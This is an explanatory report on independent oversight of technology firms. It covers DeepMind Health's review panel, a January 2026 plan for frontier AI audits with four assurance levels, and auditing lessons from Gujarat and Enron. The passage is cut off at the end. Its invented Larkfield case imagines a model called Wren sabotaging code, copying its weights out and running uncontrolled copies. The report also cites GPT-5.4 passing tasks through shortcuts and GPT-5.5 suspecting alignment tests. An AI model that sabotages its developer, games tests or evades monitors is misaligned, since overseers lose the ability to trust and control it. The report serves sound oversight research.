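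The reviewers had unusual freedom. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) explained in its first annual report that they set their own agenda, elected their own chair and signed no confidentiality agreement. They could speak to the press whenever they liked, and their only obligation was to publish a report each year. They were unpaid, but DeepMind Health gave them £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts, whom they could hire without the company's approval. They spent £59,315 in the first year, and the company agreed to cover the excess.

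Much of the first report came from specialists the reviewers had commissioned.

| Question | Who examined it | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Had DeepMind Health broken the law or its contracts? | Peter Wainman of the law firm Mills & Reeve | No evidence that it had; the Royal Free was legally responsible for the data |
| Were the app and data secure? | First Base Technologies, a security firm | 11 weaknesses, 10 of low severity and one medium |
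| Were the projects medically useful? | Specialists found through the medical royal colleges | Promising, but the company had sometimes underestimated the difficulty |
| Could hospital staff use Streams safely? | Hu-Tech, a firm of ergonomics consultants | Staff could not operate the screen in surgical gloves, and the app should warn them when it lost its signal |
| Did the company involve patients properly? | Simon Denegri, a specialist in public involvement in research | A good start, but it should be more ambitious |

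First Base spent two weeks on the security review and entered the data centre, and the panel published the results in full. Julian Huppert, the former member of parliament who chaired the panel, later asked Microsoft's health business whether it would allow the same. Huppert says in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?* that it told him there was no need because it knew its product was secure.

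The legal opinion was more contentious. In the same week as the report, the Information Commissioner, Britain's data-protection regulator, ruled that the Royal Free had broken the Data Protection Act when it supplied the records. The panel's lawyer also held the hospital responsible. The panel then declined to comment further on the use of the records in testing, which had upset people most. The campaign group medConfidential likened the report to an alibi. Quartz found that the reviewers did not seem entirely sure how DeepMind used AI on health data. DeepMind criticised itself more than its panel had, admitting that it had underestimated both the rules on patient data and public fears about a technology company working in health.

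A year later the reviewers checked whether the company had followed their advice. DeepMind Health had added a warning for lost signals, replaced a confusing response button and put much more work into consulting the public, according to the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018). The panel also accepted that the company had dealt with the security weaknesses and saw no need for another audit, although the company's reply described several of the fixes as only planned. But the panel had made no progress in getting DeepMind Health to explain its relationship with Google clearly to the public.

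The reviewers thought DeepMind Health's relationship with Alphabet, Google's parent company, could undo everything else. They asked what would happen if Alphabet told DeepMind Health to break a promise, or if new managers abandoned it. They recommended finding ways to make public commitments last through a change of leadership or a decision by the owners. Dominic King, the surgeon who led the Streams team, praised the panel in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, writing that its "robust challenges make us better" (King, 2018).

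Five months later, on 13 November 2018, King and two of DeepMind's founders announced that King's team would move to Google. *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) promised that hospitals would keep control of patient data, but did not mention the reviewers. Research Professional News reported that the move would also end the panel. According to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*, DeepMind said a panel so focused on the UK was "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international business.

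This was a reason to change the panel but a weak reason to close it. The reviewers had just drawn up 12 principles meant for health-technology companies worldwide, and DeepMind could have appointed members from other countries. Huppert called the panel's record "a mixed bag" and wrote that neither group that took over the work used an equivalent approach.

### What gave the advice weight

Axon's board had most success when the company asked it something specific. "Should body cameras recognise faces?" has a yes-or-no answer, and anyone could later check whether Axon had followed it. ATEAC's subjects were far broader, and included how AI can help authoritarian states (Piper, 2019, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*). Eight people meeting four times a year could have said interesting things about that without Google having to change anything. DeepMind's reviewers faced an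 equally broad worry about Google and medical records, and made progress by turning parts of it into questions for a lawyer and a security firm. The danger of this method is that a precise answer may not address the wider complaint, as happened with the legal question of who was responsible.

Timing mattered too. Axon consulted its board on licence-plate readers a year before the first deliveries, when the design was still easy to change. It also consulted the board early about the drone trial, but not about the larger plan that followed. By the time the members could object publicly, Smith had promised the product to a frightened country and could not withdraw it without embarrassment.

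Advice is harder to ignore when advisers have a right to publish it. A manager who rejects a private recommendation may never have to explain why. DeepMind Health knew that its reviewers would return to each of their concerns in the next year's report, where hospitals and journalists could read what the company had done. This probably influenced the company more than the first round of criticism alone. But Huppert found that journalists, used to sanitised company reports, treated minor criticisms as signs of something worse. The reviewers also had no confidentiality agreements, so they could not be told about some matters at Alphabet, the company whose decisions worried them most. It is unclear whether they had any warning of the move to Google.

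Resignation is a stronger threat, but advisers can carry it out only once. Resigning worked at Axon because nine respected people left together and explained why. Acquisti resigned from Google's council by himself, and the staff petition seems to have put far more pressure on the company than he did. The Axon advisers also lost access by leaving, since the board had shown them products that police suppliers were still considering, and they had used what they learned to inform legislators and the public. A threat to resign can therefore be more useful than a resignation, as long as the company believes it and the advisers would stay if the company gave way.

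There are only three cases here, and they are known because each ended publicly. When an adviser talks a company out of a bad idea in private, there is usually nothing to report. Axon's board persuaded the company to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media, and the members cited this in their resignation statement. If they had stayed, few people might have heard of it. Failures can stay hidden too. In the same statement, the members mention earlier advice that Axon rejected, but they do not describe it. The cases therefore cannot show how often advice works. They also concern police equipment and a hospital app, whose makers were under less pressure to release quickly than the developers of frontier models are now.

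### Five choices in designing a panel

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) divides the design of a board into five choices: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether those decisions bind the company, and its resources. The three panels made these choices very differently.

Google wanted general discussion from its advisers, Axon wanted reviews of particular products, and DeepMind Health let its panel investigate the company. Axon's and DeepMind Health's advisers gave advice specific enough for outsiders to follow up. Axon's board also had a right to be consulted, but nobody could enforce it.

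All three companies picked their own first advisers. Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who appointed the reviewers, had not worked with any of them and wanted people who would "yell at us". The reviewers still thought this was too informal and proposed fixed, staggered terms. In 2018 they agreed that their chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate new members together, but a DeepMind executive kept the final say. Google's experience suggests that a company's own staff will also care who is on a panel. The mathematicians who advise OpenAI on publishing research avoided part of this problem by choosing most of their colleagues themselves.

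Axon's advisory board decided by majority vote, so the company knew that a third of its advisers would have allowed the pilot. Making such votes binding would not by itself have prevented the 2022 announcement, because a veto over the small pilot would not have covered the plan for schools unless Axon also had to submit that plan to the board. Directors and trustees with binding powers at AI companies likewise can use them only if they learn of a decision in time.

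Much of what DeepMind's reviewers achieved depended on their resources. Their budget was small for a company of Google's size, but it paid for most of the checks in the table. The same budget would pay for far less checking of a frontier model, and would not have covered even the computing for the August 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents. Reviewers without an employer willing to donate their time struggled to keep up. From 2018 DeepMind agreed to pay each reviewer £6,157 a year. It also asked for five working days' notice of anything they published outside the annual report, which gave it time to reply but no power to block publication.

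Legal structure probably mattered most. The reviewers' agreement was with DeepMind Health, so it did not bind Google once the work moved there. The panel would have been harder to close if the agreement had also bound the parent company, Alphabet, and required any new owner of the product to keep the panel for a fixed period. Alphabet might have refused to sign, but the reviewers would then have known in 2016 how far they could rely on DeepMind's promises.

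## What would an independent audit of a frontier developer require?

DeepMind Health's reviewers got their firmest answers from the specialists they hired to check particular points, such as the law firm and the security company. An audit of a frontier developer would apply that kind of checking to the whole company. The fullest plan for one is *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026. Its first author, Miles Brundage, left OpenAI, where he worked on policy, in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. In January 2026 he also launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that campaigns for such audits. Its view, as summarised in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), is that AI companies should not be left to assess themselves.

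Several of the authors have a professional interest in the plan. Some work for METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate models. Others work for UL Solutions, a product-testing company, or the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed an insurance standard that takes audits into account. Only Brundage, as the corresponding author, necessarily endorses every claim in the paper.

### What the auditor examines

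Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to verify a developer's claims and also evaluate its practices against relevant standards, because a company can make claims that are very easy to satisfy. If a company claims only that it thought about safety before a release, an auditor could confirm this without telling the public anything useful.

The plan covers developers whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the best available. It concentrates on those that keep their model weights private, because models that anyone can download raise different problems. It also leaves out companies that only build products on someone else's model. Auditors would look at four kinds of risk:

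- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, weapons development and fraud;
- unintended behaviour, from deleting critical files to pursuing goals that the developer did not intend;
- failures of information security, including theft of model weights, leaks of customer data and sabotage of the models themselves;
- emergent social phenomena, meaning harms that arise from people's dealings with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm.

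The paper compares this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of reported harms. The list covers all of them except incidents that did not involve frontier AI, such as those with self-driving cars, and incidents that did little harm, such as invented citations in a machine learning book. By design, the list excludes slower changes in society, such as the loss of skills as people hand more of their thinking to machines.

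Miranda Bogen, who leads AI governance work at the Center for Democracy & Technology, co-wrote a paper in September noting that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The four categories cover more than catastrophic risk, but they include biased outputs only when those outputs could cause large-scale harm. An auditor following the plan might therefore overlook a model that treated some job applicants slightly worse than others.

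### Why the whole company

An auditor can reach a correct conclusion about one model and still mislead people about its developer, a problem Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness. In the invented Larkfield case, the evaluator's result was correct for the public product, but a partner firm was using a version without any filter.

A model can also become more dangerous after the audit without further training, for example if staff relax a filter, connect a new tool or change which customers get which version. An auditor also cannot judge a system by testing its parts separately. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still contribute to harm when software links many of its actions together, while strong controls can keep a model with worrying tendencies fairly safe.

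A company's security may also protect its public service well but leave its training computers or stored weights exposed. A stolen copy of the model would run without the company's safeguards. At least two frontier developers have reportedly lost AI research to theft already.

They therefore want a lead auditor to combine evidence about models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. Records of hardware use can reveal an unannounced training run or internal deployment. A company that cannot account for its computing power may not fully understand its own activities, or may be hiding some of them. Evidence about governance helps the auditor decide how far to trust the other evidence. She needs to know who wrote a document, what pressures they were under, and whether what staff say in interviews matches the written policy.

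The July attack on Hugging Face supports this approach, because most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. Auditors limited to public products would have had no reason to examine that model.

### How much access an auditor needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, concludes that rigorous audits require more than the question-and-answer ("black-box") access that any customer has. Casper also co-wrote the 2026 plan, which builds on the earlier paper's types of access.

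| Type of access | What the auditor receives | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Replies to her own questions | Find harmful behaviour that shows up in tests |
| Grey-box | Some of the model's workings, such as its chain of thought or the probabilities behind its choice of words | Compare its reasoning with its actions |
| White-box | The weights, the design and the full internal activity | Study the model's internal workings directly |
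| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, logs, documents and versions without safeguards | Check how the company built, tested and uses the model |

White-box access includes grey-box access, which includes black-box access. Outside-the-box access is separate, so an auditor could have a model's weights and still not know who approved its use or what it did last week.

At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators rarely or never saw training data or model internals. Even simple testing was difficult because companies limited how many questions evaluators could send, changed models during a test without telling them, and supplied connections with faults that appeared only after hours of work. Since then, a few organisations have been given access to models' reasoning more often. METR and Apollo have used it in evaluations of OpenAI's models since GPT-5, according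 to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

### Four levels of assurance

The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) measure how strong the auditor's evidence is, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

Suppose Larkfield's staff use a model called Wren to write code and run experiments. Larkfield claims there is little risk that Wren will act against it, for example by planting a hidden flaw in the company's software, sabotaging safety research or copying its own weights to an outside computer. Larkfield bases this claim on tests in which Wren behaved well, monitoring of Wren's actions, and limits on what Wren may do without approval.

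#### AAL-1: limited assurance

An AAL-1 audit covers one system and usually takes a few weeks, or at most a few months. The auditor can question several versions of the model, read its chain of thought and switch off some filters. She receives an organisation chart, an overview of the safeguards and written statements about training, and she interviews a few key staff. She accepts most of what the company tells her without verifying it.

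At Larkfield, the auditor runs her own tests on Wren, giving it opportunities to sabotage a task. She reads the company's risk assessment and interviews the head of monitoring, who tells her that the monitors cover all of Wren's work. She can justifiably report that she saw no sabotage in three weeks of testing and found no glaring gap in Larkfield's argument. But if one research team had switched the monitors off, she would probably not find out.

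Brundage and colleagues place METR's review of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 at this level. The review covered Anthropic's methods, test results, information about deployment and descriptions of the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other industries would not call such limited work an audit.

#### AAL-2: moderate assurance

At AAL-2, the auditor spends months or longer examining one or more systems and the company's wider practices. She gets grey-box access, samples of logs, records of how the company divides its computing power, and details of past incidents. She reads the unredacted safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. Her interviews include the security, policy and product teams.

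An independent auditor draws her conclusions mainly from evidence she has gathered herself. She repeats some of the company's tests, checks that the model she examined is the one in use, and looks for sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance in a test. She still assumes that her samples are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving her.

Larkfield's auditor now reads a sample of logs from Wren's real work and follows 20 monitor alerts to see what happened to them. Two went to an employee who had left, so nobody opened them. Larkfield fixes this, and she checks the fix. She can then conclude that in the teams and weeks she sampled, the controls worked as described apart from this fault, but she cannot rule out another copy of Wren running without controls on a computer she was never told about.

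#### AAL-3: high assurance

An AAL-3 audit lasts for years and can cover any system, process or decision. The lead auditor has white-box access to every model and continuous access to internal communications about safety and security. Automated tools alert her to changes, and an oversight body receives her unredacted reports. Someone other than the company must pay her fee.

She would probably detect most concealment. She would still have to trust that the monitoring equipment works, that nobody tampered with the hardware before it arrived, and that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent. Industry-wide weaknesses would also remain, including unknown flaws in the best available alignment techniques.

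At Larkfield, the auditor can compare the company's total computing power with the list of jobs it has disclosed, so a large unlisted copy of Wren would show up as unexplained computing use. She examines each new version when staff start using it, and specialists study its internal activity for signs of hidden aims. Her conclusion can cover every model the company uses internally, but it remains valid only while the monitoring continues.

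#### AAL-4: very high assurance

An AAL-4 auditor assumes the company will take every opportunity to cheat. Several independent teams inspect its sites without warning, and chips supply signed evidence of what they are running. The auditors take apart some of the hardware to look for tampering and offer rewards to employees who report undisclosed computing. This standard was borrowed from arms control in case the United States and China one day need it to verify an agreement on AI safety. The auditors would still have to accept the risk of a new way of cheating, or of an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

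With this evidence, a government that distrusted Larkfield could still accept that no uncontrolled copy of Wren was running on the company's computers. It would have less reason to be confident about how Wren would behave in untested situations. Inspections can show that Larkfield is telling the truth, but Larkfield may still misunderstand its own model.

#### Cost and feasibility

The table gives the authors' cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, and their forecasts of when each level would be feasible.

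| Level | Who would audit | Rough cost | Forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | One evaluation organisation or a small team | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already feasible |
| AAL-2 | Accredited evaluators, with specialists where necessary | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment in protecting secrets and standardising methods |
| AAL-3 | Several accredited auditors | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, if major investment began soon |
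| AAL-4 | Lead auditors, many specialists and probably governments | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, on the same condition |

The cost estimates may be too low. Computing alone for the August investigation of OpenAI's agents cost about as much as an entire AAL-1 audit. Auditors who use AI to read millions of words of logs could have similar computing costs.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The second group could include, for example, any company that had, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the best at the time. They considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time of writing. The forecast date for AAL-2 has passed, and the best test of the forecast is the work of the evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, which a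 later section covers.

The higher levels are difficult mainly because the auditor must establish that nothing important is missing. An employee could disable a safeguard in a moment or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. In an interview for the legal publication Lawfare, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss a related difficulty, the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose software made diesel engines run more cleanly during emissions tests. An auditor needs some way to know that the company behaves during the inspection as it normally does.

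Some of the requirements are technical. Researchers are working on ways to prove which training runs used a given set of chips, but according to the paper, these methods need much more development before they can handle frontier models. Other measures, such as rewards and legal protection for whistleblowers, are available now. The paper recommends that the leading companies be the first to try AAL-3, because they will be the first to build the most dangerous systems.

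### Standards to audit against

Larkfield claims that the risk from Wren is "low", but an auditor cannot test this claim until someone defines "low". It might mean less than one serious act of sabotage per century, or merely less risk than a human employee poses. Without an outside standard, the auditor can check only whether Larkfield has met its own definition.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no set of audit criteria is yet both widely accepted and sufficiently detailed. Existing regulations generally require developers to have some kind of safety policy but set few substantive standards for it. Auditors would have to combine these rules with international standards, good industry practice and the company's own commitments. Work on such criteria has since sped up. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 calling for standards for independent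 evaluators, and California asked a group of experts whether to define an adequate AI audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

Standards for evaluators are slightly more developed. The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, AVERI and other organisations founded in December 2025, has published a first set called AEF-1. It requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest and covers who they are, what they examined, and any limits on their access or freedom to publish.

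Detailed criteria also create a risk, because a company that knows exactly what an auditor will measure can improve its results without reducing the danger. The paper recommends keeping the goals stable while letting the methods change. It also recommends that some tests stay secret and that companies promise not to train models on them.

### Auditors and their methods

For the same reason, auditors need to choose their own methods. They decide in the plan what to measure and what counts as failure, and they can widen the audit when they find something unexpected. The August investigators of OpenAI's agents did not have this freedom under their agreement.

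An auditor who is free to choose her methods should record her main questions and criteria before she knows the results, so that she cannot adjust them to fit. She should also document her work well enough for another auditor with the same access to repeat it. The company can correct factual errors in a draft, and its objections go on the record. If it refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

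Few people, if any, have all the skills this work needs. An audit of Wren requires someone who understands how training shapes a model, someone who can look for weaknesses in Larkfield's network, and someone who can tell from interviews whether staff follow the approval process. Brundage and colleagues would let different organisations supply these people but make one lead auditor responsible for the whole report. They also propose accreditation, with a basic qualification and additional ones in fields such as biosecurity.

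Many people with the right skills own shares in AI companies or have recently worked for one. Lead auditors should have no direct stake in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team should disclose any they have. The paper also recommends cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction. If a long period would exclude too many experts, a recent employee could still work on a narrow technical question under someone else's direction.

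An audit firm should also avoid depending on one client. Other professions often treat it as a concern when one client provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees, but there are so few frontier developers that one could easily provide a larger share of an AI auditor's fees. The paper also calls for alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors, for reasons the next section explains.

Under the proposal, an oversight body would inspect auditors' work and could fine them or withdraw their accreditation. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Its board would include many people from outside both the AI and auditing industries. Setting it up properly would take legislation, so until then the proposal would rely on pressure from customers, investors and insurers.

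### When conclusions expire

Most of the evidence about Wren would soon be out of date. If Larkfield let Wren approve its own changes to the company's code a month after the AAL-2 audit, the audit's conclusion would no longer hold. The model would be the same, but the conclusion depended on a human approving those changes.

Brundage and colleagues want every audit conclusion to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model's version, its safeguards and how people use it. The company would tell the auditor about planned changes, and a significant change would suspend or downgrade the conclusion until the auditor had reviewed it. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. A large training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and automated tools would monitor anything that can change from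 day to day. There is not yet agreement on how large a change must be to count as significant.

The report should state what the auditor examined and left out, the assurance level, her conclusions and reservations, her reasoning, and any recommended fixes. The board, senior executives and, in some cases, regulators would get the full version. The company could publish a summary with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. A reader of the Larkfield summary could then tell whether the "audit" in a headline meant three weeks of questioning Wren or several months of studying the company.

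### Could auditors leak secrets?

Wider access brings a greater risk of theft, but companies already accept such risks with financial auditors, possible buyers and the security testers they pay to break into their networks. Auditors could work on the company's premises, use computers it monitors, undergo background checks and accept legal liability for leaks. The company could also split its most sensitive information among several auditors, but then fewer of them would see the company as a whole, and the plan's main purpose is to give auditors that view.

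Since Casper and colleagues wrote, OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tested a technical alternative with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. The tests ran on Nvidia chips and used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer where two parties can run a calculation without revealing their data to each other. The aim is to keep both the evaluator's test questions and the company's model private. So far the trials have involved only small models that are not in commercial use.

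Another method, the zero-knowledge proof, would let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing anything else about it, but it still takes too much computing power to use at scale. For now, the realistic way to audit large models is to give carefully vetted people access. This seems acceptable for the samples and documents an AAL-2 audit needs. At AAL-3, the auditor can see nearly everything a spy would want, so companies have more reason to be cautious.

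Secrecy rules can also make employees afraid to talk to auditors. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that after OpenAI dismissed its three safety researchers, one of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. OpenAI disputed his account. An auditor learns much less from interviews if staff are afraid, so the company would need to tell staff in writing what they may say to the auditor.

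### Can anyone measure these risks?

A harder problem is that the tests are immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from a test result about behaviour outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote the auditing plan, told NPR that results become less reliable as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents. "It's a mess," she said. The plan takes evaluators further beyond single models, although much of its evidence about companies comes from documents and interviews.

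OpenAI gives several examples of how the way a test is run and scored can change its result. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had passed some of them by exploiting shortcuts, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. In cyber tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, models performed up to 59 per cent better when given ten times as much computing power, and their scores were still rising at the largest amount tested. A test that allows little computing power could therefore make a dangerous model look safe.

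Apollo's test of GPT-5.5 is especially relevant to Wren. The testers gave the model a reason to do badly by letting it understand that a high score might lead the company to remove some of its abilities or block its release. It still answered correctly, which is reassuring. But in 52 per cent of these samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with none of the control samples. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in actual use. OpenAI did not try to settle how outsiders should evaluate misalignment, which is the subject of Larkfield's claim.

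The auditor can partly avoid the problem by relying less on Wren's good behaviour and testing what would happen if it misbehaved. She can plant a harmful change in the code to see whether the monitors catch it, or check how quickly staff can withdraw the model's permissions. These results are easier to interpret, though a capable model might find a method of sabotage she did not think of. Because the tests are immature, there is good reason to keep the audit's conclusions narrow. That is a poor reason to do without auditors, since developers rely on the same tests to judge their own models.

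### Are there enough auditors, and would they cause delay?

Very few people do this work. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist organisations had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI, including 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo. The UK's AI Security Institute was larger, with more than 100 technical staff and annual funding of £66 million. Brundage and colleagues think there could soon be enough people for broad coverage at the two lower levels if large professional firms joined with specialists and universities supplied part-time help. They do not claim this for AAL-3 or AAL-4. They also propose limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, because small auditors may otherwise refuse the riskiest work for fear of lawsuits.

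Rapid growth could lower the quality of audits. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy researcher Keller Scholl argues that a market of auditors will always put speed and cost before safety. Scholl was responding to a similar scheme, in which governments would license private verifiers. Brundage and colleagues also see this danger, so they want an oversight body that can punish poor work. If the number of auditors grows much faster than that body's ability to inspect them, Scholl will probably be right.

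Bogen doubts that even good auditors would achieve much alone. She told The Deep View that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", as Broadband Breakfast reports. The plan is partly in line with this view. It calls for governments to require audits before they buy AI for sensitive uses, and expresses hope that insurers will offer better terms to customers who choose audited models.

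Developers' main practical worry is likely to be delay. An AAL-2 audit takes months, and if every new model had to wait for one, a company that agreed to audits could fall behind one that refused. The paper therefore recommends that all frontier developers take part. It also recommends against restarting the audit for each release. Once an auditor knows how Larkfield approves models, secures its weights and responds to alerts, she can concentrate on what is different about the next version of Wren. The first audit would be slow, and a model with new abilities or much wider permissions might still have to wait.

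## How do audits fail, and does it matter who pays?

In most industries that use outside auditors, the company under audit chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next time. This gives auditors a reason to be lenient, because reporting bad news may lose them a client and a reputation for leniency may attract others. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. Their experiment in India is some of the best evidence on what happens when someone else hires the auditor.

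### The conflict of interest

Suppose the auditor at Larkfield, the invented developer, follows up 20 monitor alerts and finds that nobody opened two of them. She has to decide how prominently to report this. Her firm's contract is due for renewal in the spring, and she knows that another firm would check ten alerts for a lower fee and that its report would probably look better than hers. This gives her a reason to write a milder report even if Larkfield's managers never threaten her or ask for one.

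An adviser is in a similar position, because the company appoints her, usually pays her and can decline to renew her term. But an adviser who tells managers what they want to hear mainly misleads those managers, who can look at the evidence themselves. Customers, investors and regulators rely on an audit because they cannot see that evidence, so a biased audit may leave them worse off than no audit.

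The bias need not be deliberate. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If that is true of all auditors, better incentives may not help much.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required industrial plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, for about a day each, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The High Court, which created the scheme, included safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years and could take on at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate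 for filing inaccurate reports.

These rules did not stop plants from shopping for a favourable report. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some audits reportedly sold for as little as 10,000. At such prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the required measurements. The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

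Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues studied all 473 plants subject to these private audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 plants in a reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
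- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. These repeat measurements are known as back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system. They found 56 per cent of readings within the legal limits, whereas auditors had reported about 85 per cent, so auditors had falsely reported roughly 29 of every 100 readings as legal.

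The auditors also chose their false readings carefully. For particles in chimney gases, they reported 73 per cent of readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The back-checks found only 19 per cent in that range and 59 per cent above the limit. A figure just under the limit makes a plant look compliant without attracting attention. Auditors seem to have reported such figures for some very clean plants too, presumably because inventing a reading was cheaper than taking one.

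The back-checks found that the true readings did not cluster just under the limit. This is evidence against two innocent explanations for the cluster in the reported readings, that plants cleaned up just enough to comply or that officials set the limit at a level most plants already met.

The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, from roughly 29 readings in every 100 to 5, but did not end misreporting. Auditors under the new system still reported 39 per cent of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

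Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. They reported more pollution at plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them than at plants that had hired them, so the reform did not work simply by attracting more honest firms. This also suggests that auditors can be impartial, although random assignment removed much of the close relationship that was thought to bias them.

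About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others. This was a moderate fall relative to how widely readings vary, which is what a standard deviation measures. Nearly all of it was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. Limiting the most extreme 1 per cent of readings reduces the difference to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

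The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution and many remained over the limit. These plants also had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where the plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in less than 10 per cent of cases where it exceeded it by less than half.

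The experiment cannot show which part of the reform mattered most, and Duflo and colleagues think the parts depended on one another. An auditor could keep the higher fee or share it with the plant if there were no back-checks, and without random assignment she would still want a reputation for leniency so that plants would hire her again. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when the bonuses began, which is some evidence that they helped, but the researchers did not test them separately. They tentatively estimate that the whole package cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. The reform might have worked less well over a longer period, for example if back-checkers had begun to collude with auditors.

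### Enron and the inspectors

Enron, an American energy company, used a web of partnerships to hide its debts and collapsed in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts for years. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, so an Andersen partner who challenged the accounts would have risked more than the audit fee. Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents as investigators approached, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost nearly all its clients and employees.

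Andersen had one of the best-known names in accounting, and protecting it should have been a strong reason to be careful. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in a market with few firms have more reputation to protect, but add that recent American history suggests reputation is not enough without a regulator.

Congress responded to Enron and other scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit that decides which firms may audit listed companies, investigates them and can fine them. The act also restricted the other services an auditor may sell to a client, and made a committee of the client's directors, instead of its executives, responsible for hiring the auditor. Three former chairmen of the US securities regulator also wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not adopt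 this. The United States added something like Gujarat's back-checks but not its central pool or random assignment, and the audited company still pays its auditor.

The PCAOB inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 public companies and every three years if they audit fewer, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Inspectors select some of a firm's audits and check whether the auditors did enough work to support their opinions. In 2025 they reviewed 64 Ernst & Young audits and found serious deficiencies in three, down from 18 of 64 the year before, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. The deficiencies were in how the auditors tested revenue, income taxes and insurance reserves. Such a deficiency means that the auditor had too little evidence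 to say the client's accounts were right, not necessarily that the accounts were wrong.

The table shows the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies at the four largest firms, known as the Big Four. The figures up to 2023 come from Thomson Reuters, and the later ones come from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Flook, 2026).

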